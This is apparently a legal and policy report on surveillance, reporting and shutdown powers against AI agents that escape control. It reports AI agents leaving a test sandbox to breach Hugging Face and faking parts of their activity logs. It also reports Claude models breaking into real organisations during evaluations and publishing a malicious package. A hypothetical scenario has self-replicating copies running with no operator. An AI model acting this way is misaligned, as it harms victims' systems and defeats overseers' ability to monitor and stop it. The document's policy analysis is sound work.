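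Each company therefore held half the evidence, and they identified the intruder within a day of sharing it. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the OpenAI server's name. If the name was already in the logs on 16 July, an FBI agent who read them with Hugging Face's permission could have called OpenAI that afternoon, without a court order.

### Anthropic's undetected incidents

Hugging Face noticed that something was wrong, but the intrusions described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) went unnoticed for months. On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating from April.

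The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was online. Another took credentials from a company and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. A third stopped once it realised that its target was not part of the exercise.

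Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected the activity, and on 30 July it was still trying to contact the third. The earliest incident went undiscovered for at least 85 days. Without a complaint, the FBI had no facts on which to open an investigation, so lowering the legal threshold would not have allowed one.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, since the models were mostly following the test's instructions. That may well be right, but the distinction does not affect the delay, because a victim cannot report an intruder it has not detected.

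### The intrusion day by day

The table shows what people knew on each day of the July intrusion and what the FBI could lawfully have done. Days are counted from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. The legal columns apply the rules described above and do not record what the FBI did, which is not public.

| Date | Days passed | What people knew | Authority open to the FBI | Authority closed to the FBI |
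|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July | 0–2 | OpenAI had not noticed the escape, and no victim had complained | An assessment, which needs no particular facts | Every warrant and surveillance order, for lack of evidence |
| 11–13 July | 3–5 | Hugging Face detected an automated intruder by about the end of this period | Monitoring with Hugging Face's consent; an emergency pen register while the attack continued | Emergency disclosure by providers, because no life was in danger; FISA, without evidence of a foreign power |
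| 14–16 July | 6–8 | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI but not whose, and told law enforcement by 16 July | A full investigation; warrants for the accounts and machines the agents had used | An emergency pen register, because the attack had ended; FISA, as before |
| 17–18 July | 9–10 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its own data, and neither saw the connection | The same criminal tools | FISA, as before |
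| 19 July | 11 | OpenAI saw suspicious activity on its own systems | OpenAI's logs, if it volunteered them | A targeted order for OpenAI's logs, unless agents had noticed its server's name in the evidence |
| 20 July | 12 | The two companies matched their evidence | A subpoena or warrant for OpenAI's logs | FISA, because the models belonged to an American company |
| 21 July | 13 | The public knew | The same criminal tools | FISA, for the same reason |

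Twelve days passed between the escape and the discovery of its source. The first five, before the activity at Hugging Face ended, were a delay in detection. Hugging Face told law enforcement at most three days later. Attribution, or finding out whose model it was, took the remaining four days.

The law probably caused no delay. No public account mentions an investigator waiting for a judge, and the most useful evidence belonged to companies that were willing to share it. The main uncertainty is what happened at the FBI. If agents asked for a court order on 16 July and were still waiting on 20 July, the legal process could account for up to four days of the delay. It could not account for more, because the companies had solved the problem themselves by 20 July.

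OpenAI's own delay was longer. The alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the escape on 8 July and 54 days after the forbidden internet access on 26 May. OpenAI estimates that a newer system, which monitors its models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have saved at least nine days. But the estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

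### Whether a reporting deadline would have helped

If detection and attribution cause most of the delay, requiring developers to report escapes seems like the natural remedy. Three states have passed laws that do this, but only California's was in force in July.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, set a limit of 72 hours. In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and the most urgent are due within 24 hours, according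 to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts under SB 53 if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The July intrusion fits none of these categories.

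A fourth category comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI. Mission Local reports that outside reviewers found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is harder to establish, and the state can reasonably argue that the intrusion didn't meet that requirement.

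At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Covino and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, think the incident probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, so that a company could keep an event this serious to itself. They add that even a reportable incident requires little more than a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws.

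If the intrusion had been reportable, a deadline running from discovery would have been counted from 19 July, when OpenAI saw the alert. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 22 July and California's 15-day limit on 3 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure.

The result changes if the law also covers near misses. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server. A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 8 July, the day of the escape, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July. With the shorter deadline, a federal investigator reading Hugging Face's complaint might already have had a report describing similar AI agents at a named company.

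A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity incidents. Although officials have reason to fear a flood of trivial reports, the California Attorney General counted a little over 80 losses of control during OpenAI's testing, and a small office could read that many reports.

Reports would also have to reach someone who could use them. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but is not required to. Under Counsel Stack's text, the office must first consider trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but on 16 July it could not have named the model. An FBI agent looking for an unknown intruder could usefully ask the state what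 reports it had received.

### What the authorities did next

The FBI's role in the response to the July intrusion remains unclear. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) repeats the news agency's earlier finding that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after somebody had alerted the FBI. Forlini wrote on 29 July that it was still not clear whether and when Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. There appears to be no public record of a federal warrant, emergency order or criminal charge in the case, or of CISA using its powers.

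Congress reacted quickly but mostly with questions. Two House members introduced a bill on 23 July on shutting down dangerous models, MeriTalk reported. On 31 July, both parties' leaders on the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that the company also faced a Senate investigation.

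The public legal demands came from the states. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI to ask for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI named its models, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law, presumably the nearest suitable power. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another investigative subpoena on 2 November, 104 days after OpenAI named its models.

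These subpoenas can establish what OpenAI knew and when, which the independent review did not. Mission Local reports that the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. But a consumer-protection subpoena must be served on a known company, and it provides documents about the past, not authority to watch an AI.

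### The same days in Case C

The July intrusion ended well for investigators because OpenAI recognised its own models and could turn them off. Even on machines it controlled, OpenAI took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to find and shut down the last version of the research model. In Case C, nobody could recognise the AI or turn it off.

A rough calculation shows how the delay would change. It rests on these assumptions:

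- A victim discovers a copy on day 5 and tells the FBI on day 8, the latest dates that fit the July case.
- No developer recognises the model.
- Ten copies are running on day 0, and the number doubles every eight days.
- Half of the host machines are outside the United States, and foreign authorities take 60 days to answer a request for help.
- By day 30, the evidence has persuaded investigators that no human is directing the copies or knowingly helping them.

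The doubling time is a guess, though Zhou and Freeman thought a population on household devices might double in days. Sixty days would be fast for foreign help. In 2013, a presidential review group found that requests in the other direction, from foreign governments to the United States, took about ten months on average.

| Day | Copies | What investigators know | Authority open | Authority closed |
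|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Nothing | An assessment | Every warrant and surveillance order, for lack of evidence |
| 5 | 15 | Nothing yet, though a victim has found a copy | The victim can monitor its own system | Every warrant and surveillance order, until the victim reports |
| 8 | 20 | An automated intruder of unknown origin | An emergency pen register, with a court order by day 10; search warrants; the victim's consent | FISA, without evidence of a foreign power |
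| 12 | 28 | The addresses of some host machines | Search warrants for machines in the United States | Searches of machines known to be abroad, without foreign help |
| 30 | About 135 | Probably no human is involved | Consent of owners; the existing pen register order; some search warrants | Wiretap orders; the trespasser exception on its literal reading; traditional FISA orders |
| 68 | About 3,600 | What the first foreign authorities have found | Foreign help with the machines known on day 8 | The same orders as on day 30, and soon perhaps the pen register, which expires around day 70 |

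The doubling time greatly affects the number of copies, but not the order in which the authorities open and close. If the population doubled every four days, there would be about 1,800 copies on day 30 instead of 135.

In this version, detection takes five days and telling the FBI takes three more, as may have happened in July. On day 12, when OpenAI's staff found the answer, investigators in Case C have only a list of addresses. Until about day 30, they can still work on the theory that a person is responsible, so the law causes little delay inside the United States. Abroad, it delays them 60 days for each new group of machines, and the copies will have moved or multiplied by the time a reply comes. The NSA might be able to watch some of the foreign traffic in the meantime, if it can show a foreign intelligence purpose.

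After day 30, the legal delay has no end date, because several of the orders depend on a human suspect, and investigators now know there isn't one. Waiting longer will not change that. In the July intrusion, by contrast, learning the truth led investigators to a company that had logs.

An attack on a hospital would only partly change this. The danger to life would meet the emergency requirement for a wiretap, but agents would still have no individual to name or describe in the application due 48 hours later. Cloud companies could hand over the AI's stored messages at once if they were willing, and officers could enter a building to protect the people inside. Those powers would be available only after the AI had put someone's life at risk.

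## How British and European law frames the same task

American investigators lose authority around day 30 of Case C, where copies of an AI run without an operator, because several of their orders require the target to be a criminal, a spy or a foreign power. British law depends less on who the target is. Parliament defined the domestic security agency's job mainly by the threats it counters, and some British warrants can describe computers by their location or use.

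### What MI5 and GCHQ are for

MI5 is Britain's domestic security agency. Under the *Security Service Act 1989*, its main function is to protect national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The Act also names threats from agents of foreign powers and from actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy.

MI5's function probably covers a dangerous AI that nobody directs, although no British court appears to have decided the point. The words "in particular" make the listed threats examples rather than limits. British statutes also leave national security undefined, and in *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that threats to it may be hard to define in advance. A lawyer could still argue that the function covers only threats that come from people, because every threat on the list normally does.

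The danger would still have to be serious enough to concern national security. MI5's other two functions would not cover a lesser danger, because one is to protect the economy against the "actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands" and the other is to support the police against serious crime, which requires an offender. An AI that only copied itself between smart ovens might fall outside all three functions.

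The functions of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, are defined even less in terms of people. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets it monitor or interfere with "electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions and any equipment producing such emissions". A hijacked server produces emissions whether a person or an AI controls it. GCHQ may use these powers only for national security, for the economy in relation to persons abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Unlike the NSA's mandate, the national security purpose does not require a foreign government, organisation or person. The mandate of MI6, the overseas human intelligence agency, fits an autonomous AI less well, because its functions concern the actions and intentions of persons abroad.

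MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, has publicly treated autonomous AI as part of the agency's future work. The Independent (2025) reported that in an October 2025 speech he called for study of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. McCallum presumably thinks MI5's functions cover threats that involve no intent to harm. However, he announced no operation or new power, and his speech does not bind the courts.

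The government also funds monitoring that needs no warrant. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches public material for cases of AI systems deceiving or disobeying their users. It may spot a trend early, but a copy of an AI running on a hijacked router would have no user to post about it. The AI Security Institute studies ways to control AI models but has no statutory powers of its own. Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to make it a statutory body.

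### Warrants for people, places and activities

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most British surveillance of communications and computers. An interception warrant lets an agency read messages in transit. An equipment interference warrant lets it hack a device to obtain messages, technical data or "any other information", which is the Act's broadest heading. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals that pass between things, so agencies need authority to intercept what one copy of an AI sends to another.

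The simplest interception warrant covers a particular person or organisation, or a single set of premises. An AI is probably not a person in British law. The Interpretation Act 1978, which supplies default meanings for words in statutes, extends "person" only to bodies of persons, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected Stephen Thaler's patent applications for inventions by DABUS, treating the system as a machine. A warrant can also cover a group of persons who share a purpose or an activity, but a hundred copies of an AI would qualify only if each copy were a person.

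A warrant that names premises is more promising. If a copy of the AI is running in a house in Leeds, the agency can describe the house in the warrant without identifying who or what is sending the messages. A single warrant can cover many premises if they are all part of one investigation. This approach works badly for a large data centre, where thousands of customers share the premises.

Equipment interference warrants can define their targets in more ways. Section 101 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows a warrant to cover equipment in one location, equipment in several locations if the hacking serves a single investigation, or equipment that "is being, or may be, used for the purposes of a particular activity". A warrant for several locations must describe as many of them as is reasonably practicable, and one based on an activity must describe the activity.

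In Case C, GCHQ could ask for a warrant covering computers that run software taking instructions from a named control server. A copy that moved from Leeds to Cardiff would stay within the warrant as long as it still took those instructions. The agency would not have to identify an operator or show that anyone had committed a crime. Someone could object that equipment is "used for the purposes of" an activity only if somebody has a purpose. That reading seems strained, and the agency could avoid the argument by defining the warrant by location.

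| How the warrant is defined | Interception | Equipment interference | Use in Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or organisation | Yes | Yes | Could name a host machine's owner, but probably not the AI |
| A group with a shared purpose or activity | Yes | Yes | Only if people are working with the copies |
| One set of premises or one location | Yes | Yes | Fits a known host machine |
| Several premises or locations in one investigation | Yes | Yes | Fits a group of known host machines |
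| The activity for which equipment is used | No | Yes | Fits machines the agency has not yet found |

An equipment interference warrant lets an agency access stored messages but not intercept messages in transit. The difference can be very small in practice. EncroChat was an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and French police used software on the phones to copy messages from their memory. In 2021 the Court of Appeal in London held that the messages were in storage when they were copied, so the British authorities had been right to rely on an equipment interference warrant. GCHQ could similarly copy a command once a host machine had stored it. If a copy of the AI kept nothing in memory for long, GCHQ might also need an interception warrant.

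A British warrant makes it lawful under British law, but not German law, to hack a computer in Munich. GCHQ can also collect traffic in bulk from international cables if the main purpose is to obtain communications that individuals abroad send or receive. An AI is not an individual, but almost any such cable carries enough human messages to meet this condition, and analysts could then search the collected material for the AI's traffic. They normally need a further warrant, called a targeted examination warrant, to pick out the messages of somebody in Britain. Like an interception warrant, it can cover premises as well as a person, organisation or group, so the agency could seek one for the house where a copy of the AI was running. For material from bulk hacking, however, section 101 limits examination warrants to persons, organisations and groups, except for testing and training.

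### Necessity, proportionality and a judge

An intelligence agency's warrant may need no human suspect, but a Secretary of State must still decide that it is necessary, usually for national security or to prevent or detect serious crime, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. The minister must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The draft code of practice in the UK Parliament's *Annex G* also covers collateral intrusion, meaning intrusion on people who are not the target. In Case C, those people are the owners of the host machines.

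A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the warrant. The Commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning rather than deciding the question afresh, but must do so carefully enough to protect privacy. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but it lapses unless a Commissioner approves it by the end of the third working day after the day it was issued.

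Proportionality would probably limit an AI investigation more than the definition of a target would. A Commissioner could readily accept hacking several hundred home routers to find copies of the AI that were attacking hospitals, but the same operation would be much harder to justify if the copies had only used some spare computing power. Asking the routers' owners for consent might also be a less intrusive alternative if the agency already knew who they were and could ask without alerting the AI.

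### What the wording gains and costs

The British wording would have saved little time in the July 2026 intrusion, because the delay came from detecting and identifying the AI, but it would save more later in a case. An equipment interference warrant normally lasts six months and lets the agency keep watching, which an American search warrant usually does not. If the warrant is based on an activity, it often still covers the AI after it moves. Ministers or senior officials can add new premises to a warrant that already covers several. They normally have to notify a Commissioner but do not need prior approval. Most importantly, evidence that no human is involved does not end the investigation, because GCHQ could rely on the same national security case on day 30 as on day 8.

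A carelessly worded warrant could authorise far too much. The phrase "computers running an autonomous AI agent" describes an activity and would cover thousands of law-abiding businesses. In *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), the High Court called the powers in section 101 "very broad" and contrasted them with section 5 of the 1994 Act, under which a warrant must concern "specified" property. The court held that section 5 does not permit general warrants, which leave officers to decide whose property to search.

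Section 5 still applies to hacking that is meant to disrupt or destroy a target's computer. An agency could therefore use a broad description to watch copies of an AI but might need a more exact one to disable them. That difference seems sensible, since deleting the wrong software from a stranger's machine can do lasting harm.

The Scottish Government's *Equipment interference code of practice* presents section 101 more reassuringly, as a limit on what equipment a warrant can cover. The code also requires the police to address each warrant to an officer who is accountable for carrying it out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the limit is only as narrow as the activity the applicant chooses to describe. The machines' owners can take suspected surveillance to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears such complaints, but they will rarely know enough to complain.

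The same wording that lets a warrant follow an AI through unknown machines also applies to people, so a warrant could cover the phones of a political movement's members if a minister and a Commissioner thought it necessary and proportionate. American law prevents some of that by requiring a suspect or a foreign power. The British approach is clearly more workable for an AI in Case C, and much of the risk disappears if the warrant identifies a control server or another technical feature that uninvolved machines lack. The case for such broad wording is weaker when the targets are people.

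### The emergency shutdown amendment

Surveillance may produce evidence that an AI has to be stopped, and some British legislators want ministers to have an explicit power to stop it. The campaign group ControlAI explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs backed the proposal but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

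The House of Commons debated a proposed shutdown power on 16 June 2026. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text, which would allow regulations empowering the Secretary of State to shut down data centres or the AI systems they use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped to compromise an important network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means", and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

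This definition of an emergency does not require a human culprit. It might still exclude Case C, because the AI must be one that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A copy running undetected on a rented server is not available to anyone. The minister could argue that the public uses the same model elsewhere, but that argument would not work for a model its developer had never released. The definition also would not cover copies in people's homes.

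Another amendment debated that day would have required the national cyber incident team to send technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours if an incident materially involved an autonomous or adaptive system. This could have helped investigators more, because Institute staff who had tested the model might have recognised it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed shutdown powers again in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called them a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available or developers built it elsewhere. That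 is a fair objection to relying on a British switch alone, but if copies on British servers were attacking British hospitals, a local shutdown could at least reduce the damage.

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control and look at how companies could report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

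Days later the government tabled its own clause. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. In Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer, the clause might help Britain get information from the company, though enforcing a demand in California would be difficult. The clause would not create the kind of shutdown switch Sobel proposed. An official should check the bill's final text before relying on any of these powers.

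### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, authority over developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

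The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It requires a harmful result but no human intent. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report, including two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

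A five-day period starting on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face, would have ended on 25 July, four days after the company made a public disclosure. Developers could also dispute whether the Act covers such an event, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which a model breaks into a real company.

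In Case B, the AI Office could use these powers to get technical information that a victim or the police could not easily demand. It could help much less in Case C. If nobody recognises the model, the Office does not know which developer to ask, and it has no power to intercept messages or search a host machine.

Those powers belong to the member states. The Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act does not change that. EU law still limits what governments can require from telecommunications companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a state to order general retention of traffic records for a limited time if it faced a genuine and serious threat to national security, subject to independent review. The court described such threats as those that could destabilise a country or endanger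 its people, and an AI could meet that test without a human directing it.

National laws differ on the question that causes so much trouble in the United States. Germany's G 10 Act, which governs interception by the intelligence services, has long required evidence that "someone" is planning, is committing or has committed a listed offence before agencies monitor an individual target. French intelligence law starts with a list of purposes, such as national defence and the protection of major economic interests, and an authorisation can identify places as well as people. French officials might therefore be able to keep monitoring a copy of the AI in Lyon after German officials had lost the legal basis for monitoring one in Munich.

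Criminal investigators can now obtain some evidence from other countries faster. Since August 2026, authorities in most member states have been able to order a service provider in another member state to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, compared with the 60 days assumed earlier for foreign help. The orders are available only in criminal proceedings and only against service providers, so investigators cannot use them on a hijacked oven. The orders also become harder to justify once investigators have ruled out every human suspect.

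## Changing the law: proposals and objections

Congress could let American investigators keep watching an AI after they have ruled out every human suspect. The main AI safety bills of 2026 mostly aim to make sure that somebody can switch off a dangerous system, but some also matter for surveillance because they would let officials demand records.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct of these bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. A company falls under the bill if it meets all of these tests:

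- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down completely. CISA would write the rules within 90 days of enactment and update the definitions every year.

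The revenue test could exclude the newest models. A model that went on sale in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading the bill would not cover its developer for that model until 2027. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in that position, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites it as one of the reasons for the bill. CISA could close the gap by rule, or argue that a new version of a product is still the same technology.

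The Secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
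- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these requires a human culprit, so the bill suits an autonomous AI much better than the hacking laws do. But its concept of loss of control is far broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control does not have to be difficult and nobody has to be harmed. An AI customer service agent that began granting refunds to please customers might count. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate.

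Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred", so a forecast of danger is not enough. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data it records about the system's operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary. Notifying users could hinder an investigation, since an AI with access to a user's email might read the notice.

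A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

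The most useful part of the bill for investigators is probably the power to subpoena testimony and documents, which the bill does not limit to the companies it regulates. In Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer, CISA could demand the developer's logs instead of asking for them. But the bill leaves FISA and the Wiretap Act unchanged, so CISA could not intercept what the escaped copies send to each other.

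In Case C, where copies run without an operator, the bill would do very little. A developer can shut down its own service but not a copy on a hijacked router. If nobody recognises the model, the Secretary has no company to send an order to.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill's exclusion for testing no longer applied once the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition and that the agents were still trying to solve the test. The gap may exist because the draft on Lieu's website is dated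 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Congress could close it by excluding a test only while the system remains inside the test environment.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority. The Senate appears to have no companion bill.

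### Rival bills

The main alternative in the U.S. House is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one that a developer uses only internally. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how much they have earned from it.

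The threshold for an order is much higher than in Lieu's bill. The Secretary must find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July intrusion probably would not have met that test. The procedure is also more detailed. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each must state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order.

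The bill's reporting rule would help investigators more. A developer would have to report "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill covers loss of control even if no one is killed or injured, so it would arguably have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July. However, the bill does not define loss of control, and the reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who opt in, not automatically to the FBI. Congress would do well to add the FBI as a recipient.

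The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own new reporting, transparency and audit obligations. That would affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

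Senators have also proposed AI laws, but none of these proposals seems to include a new power to intercept communications. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. A draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A more drastic bill, reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

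### The export-control order of June 2026

The FRONTIER Act would also bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. This provision was presumably a response to the Commerce Department's action a month earlier.

On Friday 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign nationals inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

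David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It supported a power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create one with a fair and transparent process.

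Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

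The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the controls to a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It found the controls new in two ways. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly argues that these powers concern separate transfers of an identifiable item, not a service that is always online. Rozenshtein still thought the legal basis plausible, especially for the weights, but called on Congress to set proper standards.

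Members of both parties wanted to know what the standards were. Lieu and Obernolte both signed a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), to ask whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get its own model back. The head of the department's export bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

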